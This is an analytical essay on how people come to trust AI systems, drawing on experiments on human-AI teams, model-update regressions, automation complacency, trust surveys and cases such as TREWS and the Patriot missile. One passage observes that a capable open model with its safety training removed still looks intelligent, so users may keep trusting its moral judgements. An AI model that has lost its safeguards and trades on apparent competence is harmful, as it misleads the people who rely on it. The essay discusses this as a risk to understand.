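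How a machine communicates may also affect trust. In Zhang's experiment, people talked briefly with a chatbot that gave moral judgements. Zhang told PsyPost that trust depended less on whether the AI sounded warm or cold than on whether its way of communicating suited the situation (*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*). However, a suitable tone is poor evidence that the advice is sound or that the developers mean well.

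### Inferring morality from intelligence

Performance and morality are hard to separate in an experiment because people infer one from the other. In Myers and Everett's pilot studies, when a breakthrough increased an AI's intelligence, participants also rated it as more moral. They thought it was more dangerous too, so their opinion of it did not improve in every respect. Across nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, Myers and Everett found that people inferred both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence.

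This complicates the evidence that competence drives trust. Making a machine more accurate may also make it seem better intentioned, and some of the resulting trust could come from that impression. Experiments that measure only overall trust cannot separate the effect of perceived intentions from that of perceived competence. Perceived intentions probably matter little for a device that inspects drinking glasses, but they could matter considerably for a chatbot that gives personal advice.

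Researchers disagree about whether a machine's intelligence is a reason to trust its morals. The orthogonality thesis, from AI safety research, holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, so its intelligence reveals nothing about what it wants. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis, asks how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Some philosophers hold instead that moral truths are facts a more intelligent agent could discover more easily, and that any rational agent who grasps a moral reason is thereby motivated to act on it. Myers and Everett consider the question unsettled, and argue that this uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about trusting a machine's morals on the basis of its intelligence.

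For current systems, inferring a model's morals from its intelligence often gives roughly the right result. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety training, which users seldom see. If someone removes that training from a capable open model, its answers may look just as intelligent as before, and people who judge its morals by its intelligence will go on trusting it.

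## Why the most accurate machine may not make the best team

Developers usually train a machine to be as accurate as possible on its own, even when a person will decide what to do with its output. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) argues that this can make the team perform worse, just as the best-ranked tennis player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. A team's result depends on which cases the machine gets wrong and whether its user checks them, which an accuracy score doesn't measure.

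### Accepting advice or solving the case

Bansal and colleagues model one person working with one machine. For each case, the machine recommends an answer and reports its confidence, *p*. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A person who solves the case alone is right with probability *a*. A correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *β* points. The person also loses *λ* points for the time and effort of solving a case alone, a deduction that does not apply to accepting the machine's answer.

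If the machine is right as often as its confidence implies, the average results are

accepting: *p* − *β*(1 − *p*)

solving: *a* − *β*(1 − *a*) − *λ*.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*).

Suppose the person never makes a mistake (*a* = 1), solving a case takes half a point off the score (*λ* = 0.5) and a wrong answer takes off one point (*β* = 1). The person should then accept any answer from the machine with a confidence of at least 0.75. If a wrong answer took off five points, the threshold would rise to about 0.92.

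The table compares two invented machines over 100 cases, using the threshold of 0.75.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the person accepts | 50, at confidence 0.98 | 70, at confidence 0.97 |
| Cases the person solves | 50, at confidence 0.72 | 30, at confidence 0.50 |
| Machine's accuracy | 85% | 82.9% |
| Points from accepted cases | 48 | 65.8 |
| Points from solved cases | 25 | 15 |
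| Team's total | 73 | 80.8 |
| Team's accuracy | 99% | 97.9% |

Machine B is less accurate, but the team scores more with it. Most of its errors fall on doubtful cases, which the person solves anyway, so those errors don't lower the team's score. It is also confident about 20 more cases, which saves the person 10 points of effort.

The team makes more mistakes with machine B (2.1 per 100 cases) than with machine A (1 per 100), so B is the better teammate only because the score also counts effort. If a wrong answer lost the team more than about 8 points, it would score higher with machine A.

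The result also depends on the person's skill. Suppose the person solves only 80% of the doubtful cases correctly. Solving one then earns 0.1 points on average, while accepting one of machine A's doubtful answers earns 0.44. A person who knows this will accept all of machine A's answers, and the team will score 70 with machine A and 68.8 with machine B. But if the person wrongly believes they never make mistakes, they will keep solving the doubtful cases, and the team will score only 53 with machine A and still 68.8 with machine B. The team does better with the less accurate machine when the person overrates their own judgement, as many of Dietvorst's participants did.

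### Training a machine for the team

Bansal and colleagues then trained classifiers to maximise the team's points instead of their own accuracy. They used two artificial datasets and four real ones, which concerned German loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. They trained two types of classifier on each dataset, which gave 12 comparisons with ordinary training. The team's expected points rose in 10 of the 12. But when they counted points from actual outcomes, the team did worse in all eight comparisons on real data.

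The table shows the results for the simpler type, a linear classifier. The first figure in each cell comes from ordinary training and the second from training for the team.

| Dataset | Machine's accuracy | Expected points per case | Actual points per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 72.9% / 48.2% | 0.487 / 0.500 | 0.575 / 0.500 |
| German loans | 75.4% / 73.9% | 0.529 / 0.529 | 0.594 / 0.575 |
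| Hospital deaths | 88.1% / 87.7% | 0.694 / 0.760 | 0.800 / 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% / 49.9% | 0.485 / 0.500 | 0.520 / 0.500 |

On credit risk, the retrained classifier was unsure about every case, so the modeled person had to solve them all. A person who makes no mistakes earns 0.5 points per case that way, which is exactly the team's new score. The expected score therefore rose because the machine stopped helping. Yet the ordinary classifier had been useful, since the team's actual score with it was 0.575 points per case.

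Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two scores to a common problem in machine learning, in which improving the quantity used in training does not improve the result developers want. A more specific cause may be their definition of expected points, which scores each accepted answer by the probability the machine gave to the correct label. Suppose a machine answers ten cases with 90% confidence and gets nine right. The average probability it gave to the correct label is 82%, so its expected score is 0.64 points per case. If it gave the same answers with 100% confidence, the average would be 90% and the expected score 0.80. The actual score is 0.80 both times, so training can raise the expected score just by making the machine more confident.

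To find out whether better classifiers existed, the researchers reduced each real dataset to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier that earned the most actual points. On new data, these classifiers gained 0.007 points per case for reoffending and 0.005 for hospital deaths, but lost 0.004 for credit risk and 0.016 for German loans. On one of the artificial datasets designed to illustrate the argument, the gain was 0.068. Maximising accuracy can therefore be the wrong goal, but on these real datasets it lowered the team's score little or not at all.

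No people took part in these tests. Bansal and colleagues assumed that users act rationally, can rely on the machine's reported confidence and are equally accurate on every case. These assumptions often don't hold for real users. Rechkemmer and Yin's participants did not follow a model more when it reported higher confidence, and cases that confuse a machine may confuse people too. Bansal and colleagues also warn that automatically accepting every confident answer would be dangerous in practice, because a machine can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

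### Errors that people can predict

Users who cannot rely on a machine's stated confidence can still learn from experience where it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. To study how well people learn this boundary, they had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play an online game that involved inspecting objects on an assembly line.

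A machine called Marvin labeled each object as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so players could learn when to doubt Marvin but not how to judge the objects themselves.

If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average, and so does one who always presses the button. A player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong earns 3.2 cents per object, so all of the team's profit comes from knowing this error boundary.

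In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of this player's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

Players scored higher when a single rule, such as "red squares", described Marvin's errors than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible rules to consider.

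Players also struggled with unreliable rules. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, players still improved with practice. When it also failed on 15% of the other objects, the share of players who made the best choice stayed near 50%. This may be partly because they had less to gain. Accepting an object outside the rule now earned 1 cent on average, down from 4, so a cautious player lost little by pressing the button instead.

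The researchers had 25 players in each condition and excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying. This exclusion may make the error boundaries look easier to learn than they were. The game also gave players immediate feedback and a button that was never wrong, and most workers have neither.

Even so, the results explain why two equally accurate machines can make very different teammates. The vehicle classifier that often fails at night would be fairly easy to work with, because its users can tell when it is dark. If the same number of errors were scattered randomly over day and night, users would have to check everything or accept the errors.

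### Updates that add unexpected errors

A user's knowledge of the error boundary can become wrong when the developer updates the machine. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust the advice on those patients.

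To measure this problem, the researchers define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. In an experiment with the Marvin game, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players did better after the update if it only removed errors. If it added errors in new places, they did worse than players whose machine had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the error boundary again.

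Under the game's payoffs, the loss can be large. A player who knows the old boundary perfectly earns 320 cents per 100 objects. Suppose the update corrects all 20 old errors and adds 15 new ones elsewhere. A player who keeps to the old rule will press the button for the 20 objects that Marvin now gets right and accept his answers for the other 80, of which 15 are wrong. That player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If the update had only removed five of the old errors, the same player would still earn 320 cents, and could earn 340 after learning the new boundary.

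Ordinary training does not prevent such changes. When the researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the second version performed better in every test, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score is probably a poor guide to updates of good systems. At 0.40, the new version fails on 60% of the cases that the old one got right, so the two versions cannot both be more than about 62.5% accurate.

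Developers can improve compatibility by penalizing errors during training on cases that the previous version got right. In the researchers' tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could require a significant loss.

Later research has found the same kind of regression in language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that in some updates more than 60% of the results got worse in this way, and that the problem was greater when the new model was only slightly better overall. Training an additional component, called an adapter, reduced these regressions.

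Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When one Qwen model replaced another, the answer to a question about the loudest animal on Earth changed from the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, to the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, and the newer versions failed on 10 to 17 of those. No single warning sign identified such failures across all tasks and updates. The models were small and did not use a separate reasoning phase, so the rates may differ for the strongest current systems. The study did not test whether the changes misled users, who may never have learned when the older model was likely to be wrong.

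### Why people miss rare errors

Rare errors can also be harder to catch, because people who supervise a machine that is nearly always right may stop checking it carefully. Researchers call this automation complacency. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists it among the problems of badly designed collaboration, in which people "become less vigilant after repeated exposure to accurate outputs".

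Suppose a reviewer becomes suspicious of 80% of a machine's wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

| Machine's accuracy | Wrong outputs | Justified suspicions | False suspicions | Share of suspicions that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 99% | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.8 | about 50 | 1.6% |

The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in every row, but with the most accurate machine, about 98% of the reviewer's suspicions are wrong. A reviewer who investigates them will learn that doubting the machine is usually a waste of time.

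Ignoring these suspicions can be rational. With the 99% accurate machine, a suspicious output has an 86% chance of being right. In Bansal's model, a person who makes no errors should accept it if the threshold is 75%, as in the example with machines A and B. But if a wrong answer lost 50 points, the threshold would be 99%, and the person should investigate a suspicious output even from the 99.9% accurate machine. Complacency is therefore most dangerous where errors are rare and very harmful.

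If reviewers check a machine less as it becomes more accurate, the team's results can get worse or better, depending on how much the machine improves. Suppose a machine is 90% accurate and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so that 2% of the final answers are wrong. If the machine improves to 97% and the reviewers stop checking, 3% of the final answers will be wrong. If it improves to 99%, only 1% will be wrong, even without checking.

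Experiments give mixed evidence on how accuracy affects vigilance. In Jones's experiment, a record of confirmed successes made students more likely to accept a wrong answer, but students in Dzindolet's experiment relied on wrong advice about as much regardless of the aid's accuracy. Neither experiment tested people over months of nearly perfect machine performance.

### What studies of human-AI teams have found

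*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper compared the combination with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations (*g*), with 95% confidence intervals.

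| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

In both analyses, AI helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In Mishra's used-car experiment, too, people who had the model's advice were less accurate than the model alone.

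In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations beat both people alone and the AI alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and a 73% accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
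|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have correctly answered at least 63% of the cases the AI got wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. On the hotel reviews, people were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

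The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost performance on decisions (*g* = −0.27) but seemed to gain on tasks such as writing or making images (*g* = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that creative work gives people and AI more opportunity to divide the work. In more than 95% of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

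The average loss may depend on which studies the analysts include. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23. But the loss reappeared in the 2026 analysis, which covers more recent AI and almost none of the same studies.

The 2026 result also has weaknesses. The analysis includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 results, from 54 experiments, allow a comparison with the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger improvements over people alone, which suggests the average improvement may be too high. The AI agents could have made mistakes, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. However, a second AI system from another developer found no errors in the numbers extracted from its own sample of 30.

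*AutoAnalysis* also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments assigned separate parts in advance. The new result is only a correlation, and studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment was one session of 30 cases with no practice, and only ten papers included any feedback on the correct answers.

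Berger and colleagues compared the combination's performance with the better partner's in each group of studies. Each interval is a 95% credible interval, the range in which the true value probably lies given the data and their statistical model.

| Conditions | Average difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
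| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations may help only people who can check whether the explained answers are right. This would account for the lack of overall benefit in the 2024 analysis, since most of the studies that provided explanations gave no feedback.

The evidence is only suggestive, because none of the studies randomly assigned feedback and the estimates are imprecise. If Berger and colleagues are right, the average loss describes new users of a machine better than experienced ones. But even experienced users get little feedback in many workplaces.

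### How much a team can gain

Even someone who always chooses correctly between their own answer and the machine's will be wrong when both answers are wrong. How often this happens depends on the correlation between their errors, *ρ*. If *h* is the person's error rate and *m* is the machine's, then

share of cases both get wrong = *hm* + *ρ*√[*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*)].

The table applies this to a person and a machine that are each 80% accurate.

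| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Best possible accuracy from choosing between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

A machine that fails on the same cases as its user adds little to the team, however accurate it is. Replacing it with an equally accurate machine that makes different errors could help the team more than a small increase in accuracy would.

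Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, ask how much of this potential a team can use if it has only the two answers and each member's confidence. They propose a threshold for the correlation, *ρ*\*, above which no rule for combining this information can beat the better member. For members with equal accuracy *a*, their formula becomes

*ρ*\* ≈ *a*²/(1 − *a*).

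At 50% accuracy, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. Guo and colleagues summarise the result as *ρ*\* ≈ *a*, which they acknowledge holds only near 50%. At 80%, the formula gives 3.2, but no correlation can exceed 1. Their plain-language explanation nonetheless gives a threshold of 0.8 for members who are 80% accurate. It then adds that nearly perfect members need errors with almost no correlation, which contradicts the approximation. The formula therefore can't be used to set a correlation limit for accurate teams.

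A strict cut-off is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, in which each member's judgement is a signal with bell-curve noise and the team can recover those signals from confidence scores. If two equally good members have noise that is not perfectly correlated, averaging their signals cancels some of it, so the team does better than either member. With two members who are 75% accurate and a correlation of 0.8 between their signals, the average would be right about 76% of the time, a small gain that a strict cut-off would rule out.

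The data support this weaker conclusion. Guo and colleagues paired people with AI models on an image classification task and calculated how well each of 4,000 pairs could do. Pairs below their estimated threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average over the better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which could be due to chance. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence was a much better guide to its errors than the other's.

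The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI made more accurate diagnoses than either alone because people and AI made different errors. These gains came from combining answers with a formula, and Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when people and AI judge separately. When a person instead considers the AI's advice, they may copy its errors if they see its answer first, or overrule it when it is right if they have the final say.

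### When the machine does better alone

If a machine is much better than its user, the team might do best by leaving the user out. A person who makes the final decision could match the machine by accepting every answer, and does worse only by overruling it when it is right.

Suppose a machine is 95% accurate, a person is 80% accurate and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the person is right and the machine wrong in 4, and the machine is right and the person wrong in 19. If the person corrects the machine in 80% of the first group, the team gains 3.2 correct answers, but wrongly overruling the machine in just 17% of the second group cancels that gain. To improve on the machine, the person has to be very good at judging which of them is right when they disagree, and this becomes harder as the machine improves.

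People may also give too much weight to a machine's agreement with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies people who treat a machine's advice as independent of their own information when both partly rely on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and a positive test multiplies the odds by four. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the chance is now 50%. A doctor who has already taken the test into account may then see an AI recommendation based on the same test, multiply the odds by four again, and conclude that the chance is 80%, though the AI has added no information.

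In Amin and colleagues' model, advice helps only if the benefit of its new information outweighs the harm from mistakes people make in using it. Whether it helps depends on how much of the machine's information the person already has.

| Overlap between their information | Weak machine | Stronger machine | Very strong machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Person with advice | Person with advice | Machine alone |
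| Intermediate | Person alone | Person with advice | Machine alone |
| High | Person alone | Person alone or machine alone | Machine alone |

In every row of the table, the machine eventually becomes strong enough to make the best decisions alone. But this conclusion rests on the assumption that the machine keeps improving while people keep counting shared evidence twice. If people learned to use advice better, they could keep improving the machine's decisions for longer.

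Removing the person also makes sense only if the machine is better at the whole job under the conditions in which it will work. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled compare performance on tasks that people and AI can each do alone. They provide little evidence about work that needs both, or about how machines perform on cases unlike those in their tests. A doctor may notice something during an examination that is missing from the patient's records. The machine lacks that information, so the doctor's contribution may be valuable even if the machine is usually more accurate.

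Where the law or safety requires a human decision, an organisation cannot use the machine alone, so it needs to know whether people do better with the machine than without it. In both of Vaccaro's analyses, they usually do. Where automation is possible, the machine could decide only the kinds of case on which it reliably beats people, and people could decide the rest without first seeing its answer. To divide the work this way, the organisation would need to know which kinds of case the machine gets wrong, and check again after every update.

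## Surveys and deployed systems

Surveys record what people say about the systems around them, and case studies record what happened when someone relied on a machine or refused to. Neither assigns people at random to better and worse machines, so neither can separate the effect of a machine's competence from other differences between users. But they cover higher stakes and longer use than laboratory experiments do, and they include systems that their own developers do not fully trust.

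### Trust in different kinds of AI

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked "How willing are you to trust AI?", naming a specific application, and counted everyone who was at least "somewhat willing". Like Mayer and colleagues, they define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so their question measures something closer to intended reliance than to an attitude.

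| Type of AI | Willing to trust | Neither | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Human resources | 42% | 19% | 39% |

Healthcare came first in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues attribute this to the direct benefit of better diagnosis and to people's existing trust in medical professionals. Observed accuracy is unlikely to explain it, because most patients cannot find out how often a hospital's system is right, whereas many people use chatbots every week and can catch some of their mistakes.

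People also rate AI's competence more highly than its ethics. In the same survey, 65% agreed that AI systems are technically able, for example that they produce accurate and reliable output, while 52% agreed that they are safe and ethically sound. Only 46% were willing to trust them overall, so at least 19% of respondents considered AI technically able but were not willing to trust it.

Trust in AI varies between countries far more than the systems themselves do. In Nigeria, 79% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with about 25% in Finland. Trust varies almost as much among software developers from different countries, although they use many of the same products. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. People in some countries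 may choose positive answers more readily, and tools may work less well in some languages, but gaps this large are hard to explain by performance alone.

Gillespie and colleagues also used a statistical model to examine what predicts trust. The strongest predictor was whether people thought the laws and safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI, followed by the benefits they saw in AI. These are correlations between opinions in one questionnaire, and the researchers did not measure how well any system performed. Competence was not in the model, but it may still matter, because seeing a benefit depends partly on finding that a system works.

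### Whether trust falls as use rises

AI systems have improved greatly in recent years, so if competence drives trust, trust should have grown. Three series of surveys provide a rough test of this.

| Survey | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 17 countries, 2022 to 2024 | Employees using AI at work: 54% to 67% | Willing to rely on AI: 52% to 43% |
| Stack Overflow, developers, 2024 to 2025 | Using AI tools: 62% to 79% | Distrusting their accuracy: 31% to 46% |
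| Google's DORA, software professionals, 2024 to 2025 | Using AI: 76% to 90% | Little or no trust in AI: 39% to 30% |

Use rose in all three. Trust fell in the first two and rose in the third.

The fall in the first row was widespread. Willingness to rely on AI dropped in 12 of the 17 countries, and the share of people worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%. Gillespie and colleagues think people learned more about AI's limitations by using it. However, the earlier survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT. People asked about "AI systems" in 2022 may have thought of face recognition or film recommendations, while those asked in 2024 may have thought of chatbots that invent facts. If so, the fall reflects opinions of different technologies rather than a loss of trust in one that had improved.

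Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its survey in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI output, 46% distrusted it and only 3% trusted it highly. Stack Overflow cautions in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that a neutral answer introduced in 2025 redistributed students' responses about trust. This change could explain part of a fall in trust, but it should also have reduced distrust, which rose by half.

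DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals in 2025. TechTarget (2025) reports that the share who trusted AI "a little" or "not at all" fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30%, which implies that the share who trusted it at least "somewhat" rose from about 61% to 70%. The article also reports that this second share fell from 87.9% to 70%, but the 87.9% is inconsistent with the 39.2% and probably includes people who answered "a little".

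The two developer surveys may disagree because of their wording. Stack Overflow asked about the accuracy of AI output and let people say that they distrusted it. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from its work on generative AI, asks how much people trusted "the quality of the output from AI-generated code" over the past three months, with answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". A developer who finds the code useful but often slightly wrong could reasonably report distrust in the first survey and some trust in the second.

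Neither sample is random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Both publishers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Stack Overflow licenses its archive of human-written answers to AI companies as a way to make their products more trusted, and Google sells AI coding tools.

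### The 2026 developer survey

In October 2026, Stack Overflow announced that trust had soared. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 respondents answered a question about how much they trusted the output of AI tools and agents in their work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
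| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's figures for 2025 and 2026 can't show whether developers' trust in AI rose, because the answer options changed from degrees of trust and distrust to circumstances in which respondents would trust AI. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could pick "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without having changed their mind. Stack Overflow counts every 2026 answer that expresses trust under some condition and calls the total, 87%, a huge increase from 31% the year before.

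The most popular answer may hardly describe trust, because Lee and See's definition requires an uncertain outcome and possible harm, and a developer who checks every output before using it has removed much of both. Only 6.6% chose the one answer that explicitly extended trust to important decisions. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) notes that 83% of respondents to the same survey used at least one AI tool at work.

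Answers to Stack Overflow's question about general attitudes have been steadier. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 72% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then rose slightly to 62% in 2026. Models became much better at programming over those two years, and developers are better placed than most people to notice, but they did not come to like the tools more.

### Why people use tools they do not fully trust

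People need less trust to benefit from a machine's answer when they can check it, and programmers can often do this easily by running the code or its tests. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake reaches customers. Ardan Labs reports that about 75% find AI useful for writing software and 35% for communication, which has no equivalent of a test.

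Half the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey thought they would be left behind if they did not use AI. A person under that pressure may adopt a tool they consider mediocre.

Average trust among users can fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 62 of 100 developers use AI and 31 of those users trust it, which is 50%. If another 17 start using it because their employers insist, and only two of them trust it, the figure drops to 33 out of 79, or 42%. A survey of users alone would record a decline in trust that came entirely from wider use.

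The contrast between high use and low trust, which Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) calls a paradox, also depends partly on which figures are compared. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever*, only 28% of DORA's respondents said they relied on AI "a lot" or "a great deal", and 24% trusted it that much. The 24% is far below the 90% who use AI at all, but close to the 28% who rely on it heavily.

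Frequent users of AI tend to be more positive about it. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI for 47% of weekly users and 38% of daily users. This may be because daily users have seen more good results or because people who trust the tools use them daily, both of which Lee and See's model predicts.

People's accounts of how they check AI output may not match what they do. Two thirds of the employees in the 47-country survey admitted relying on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Programmers may check more carefully than other employees, or they may only report that they do.

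### Capable machines that people held back from using

Accidents and abandoned projects show what can happen in real work, but not how often. If operators followed a false alarm in ten known accidents, they followed 1% of false alarms if there were 1,000, but half if there were only 20. Investigators seldom know the total, because nobody writes a report when an operator ignores a false alarm and nothing happens. They also cannot rerun an event with one condition changed, so the cause they name is a judgement.

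SWORDS, a small, armed, remote-controlled tracked robot that the US Army fielded in Iraq in 2007, is the standard example of a machine that soldiers did not use. According to the usual source, *Recommended roles for uninhabited team members within mixed-initiative combat teams* (Ogreten, Lackey and Nicholson, 2010), the robot could do its job and would have kept soldiers out of danger, but they never used it in combat because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it in dangerous situations.

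This case fits the view that trust depends on competence at least as well as it fits researchers' reading of it as competence without trust. A gun moving without a command is a performance failure. SWORDS may have completed nearly all its trials and still have been unsafe to stand beside, since one unintended movement could kill a member of its own side. The soldiers' distrust may therefore have been well calibrated to the failure they cared about. It is also unclear from the account how far individual soldiers refused the robot and how far their commanders held it back.

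Hospital records give more detailed evidence of under-use. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, examined 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a doctor or another senior clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, patients were less likely to die in hospital, by 3.3 percentage points after adjustment for how ill they were. For about 39% of the patients, no clinician confirmed the alert in that time.

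In a companion paper, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), Henry, Adams and colleagues report that clinicians evaluated 89% of all alerts and confirmed 38% of those. A clinician who dismisses a false alarm is relying on the system appropriately, so the 38% figure does not by itself show widespread distrust. Unconfirmed alerts for patients who did have sepsis are better evidence of under-use, although a busy doctor may have treated the patient without recording a confirmation, or may not have seen the alert in time.

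The benefit is uncertain for a similar reason. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to confirm alerts, and those who responded quickly may have given better care in other ways. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to confirm later ones correctly. In interviews for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), clinicians said they had come to trust the system through experience and because experts endorsed it, without understanding how it worked. Their early reluctance may therefore have been partly because they had not yet seen the system perform well.

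### Operators who trusted too much

The Patriot missile defence system, whose pre-war tests did not cover the conditions it faced in Iraq, is also the best-known military case of over-reliance. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reconstructs its last fatal error. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a mission over Baghdad when a Patriot unit's computer classified the leading aircraft as a ballistic missile. The tactical director told the crews to bring their launchers to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired within seconds and killed the pilot.

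Investigators partly blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues add conditions that may have produced that trust: the operators were young and junior, their branch of the army encouraged faith in the technology, their training included little practice in telling friendly aircraft from missiles, and they feared a chemical attack.

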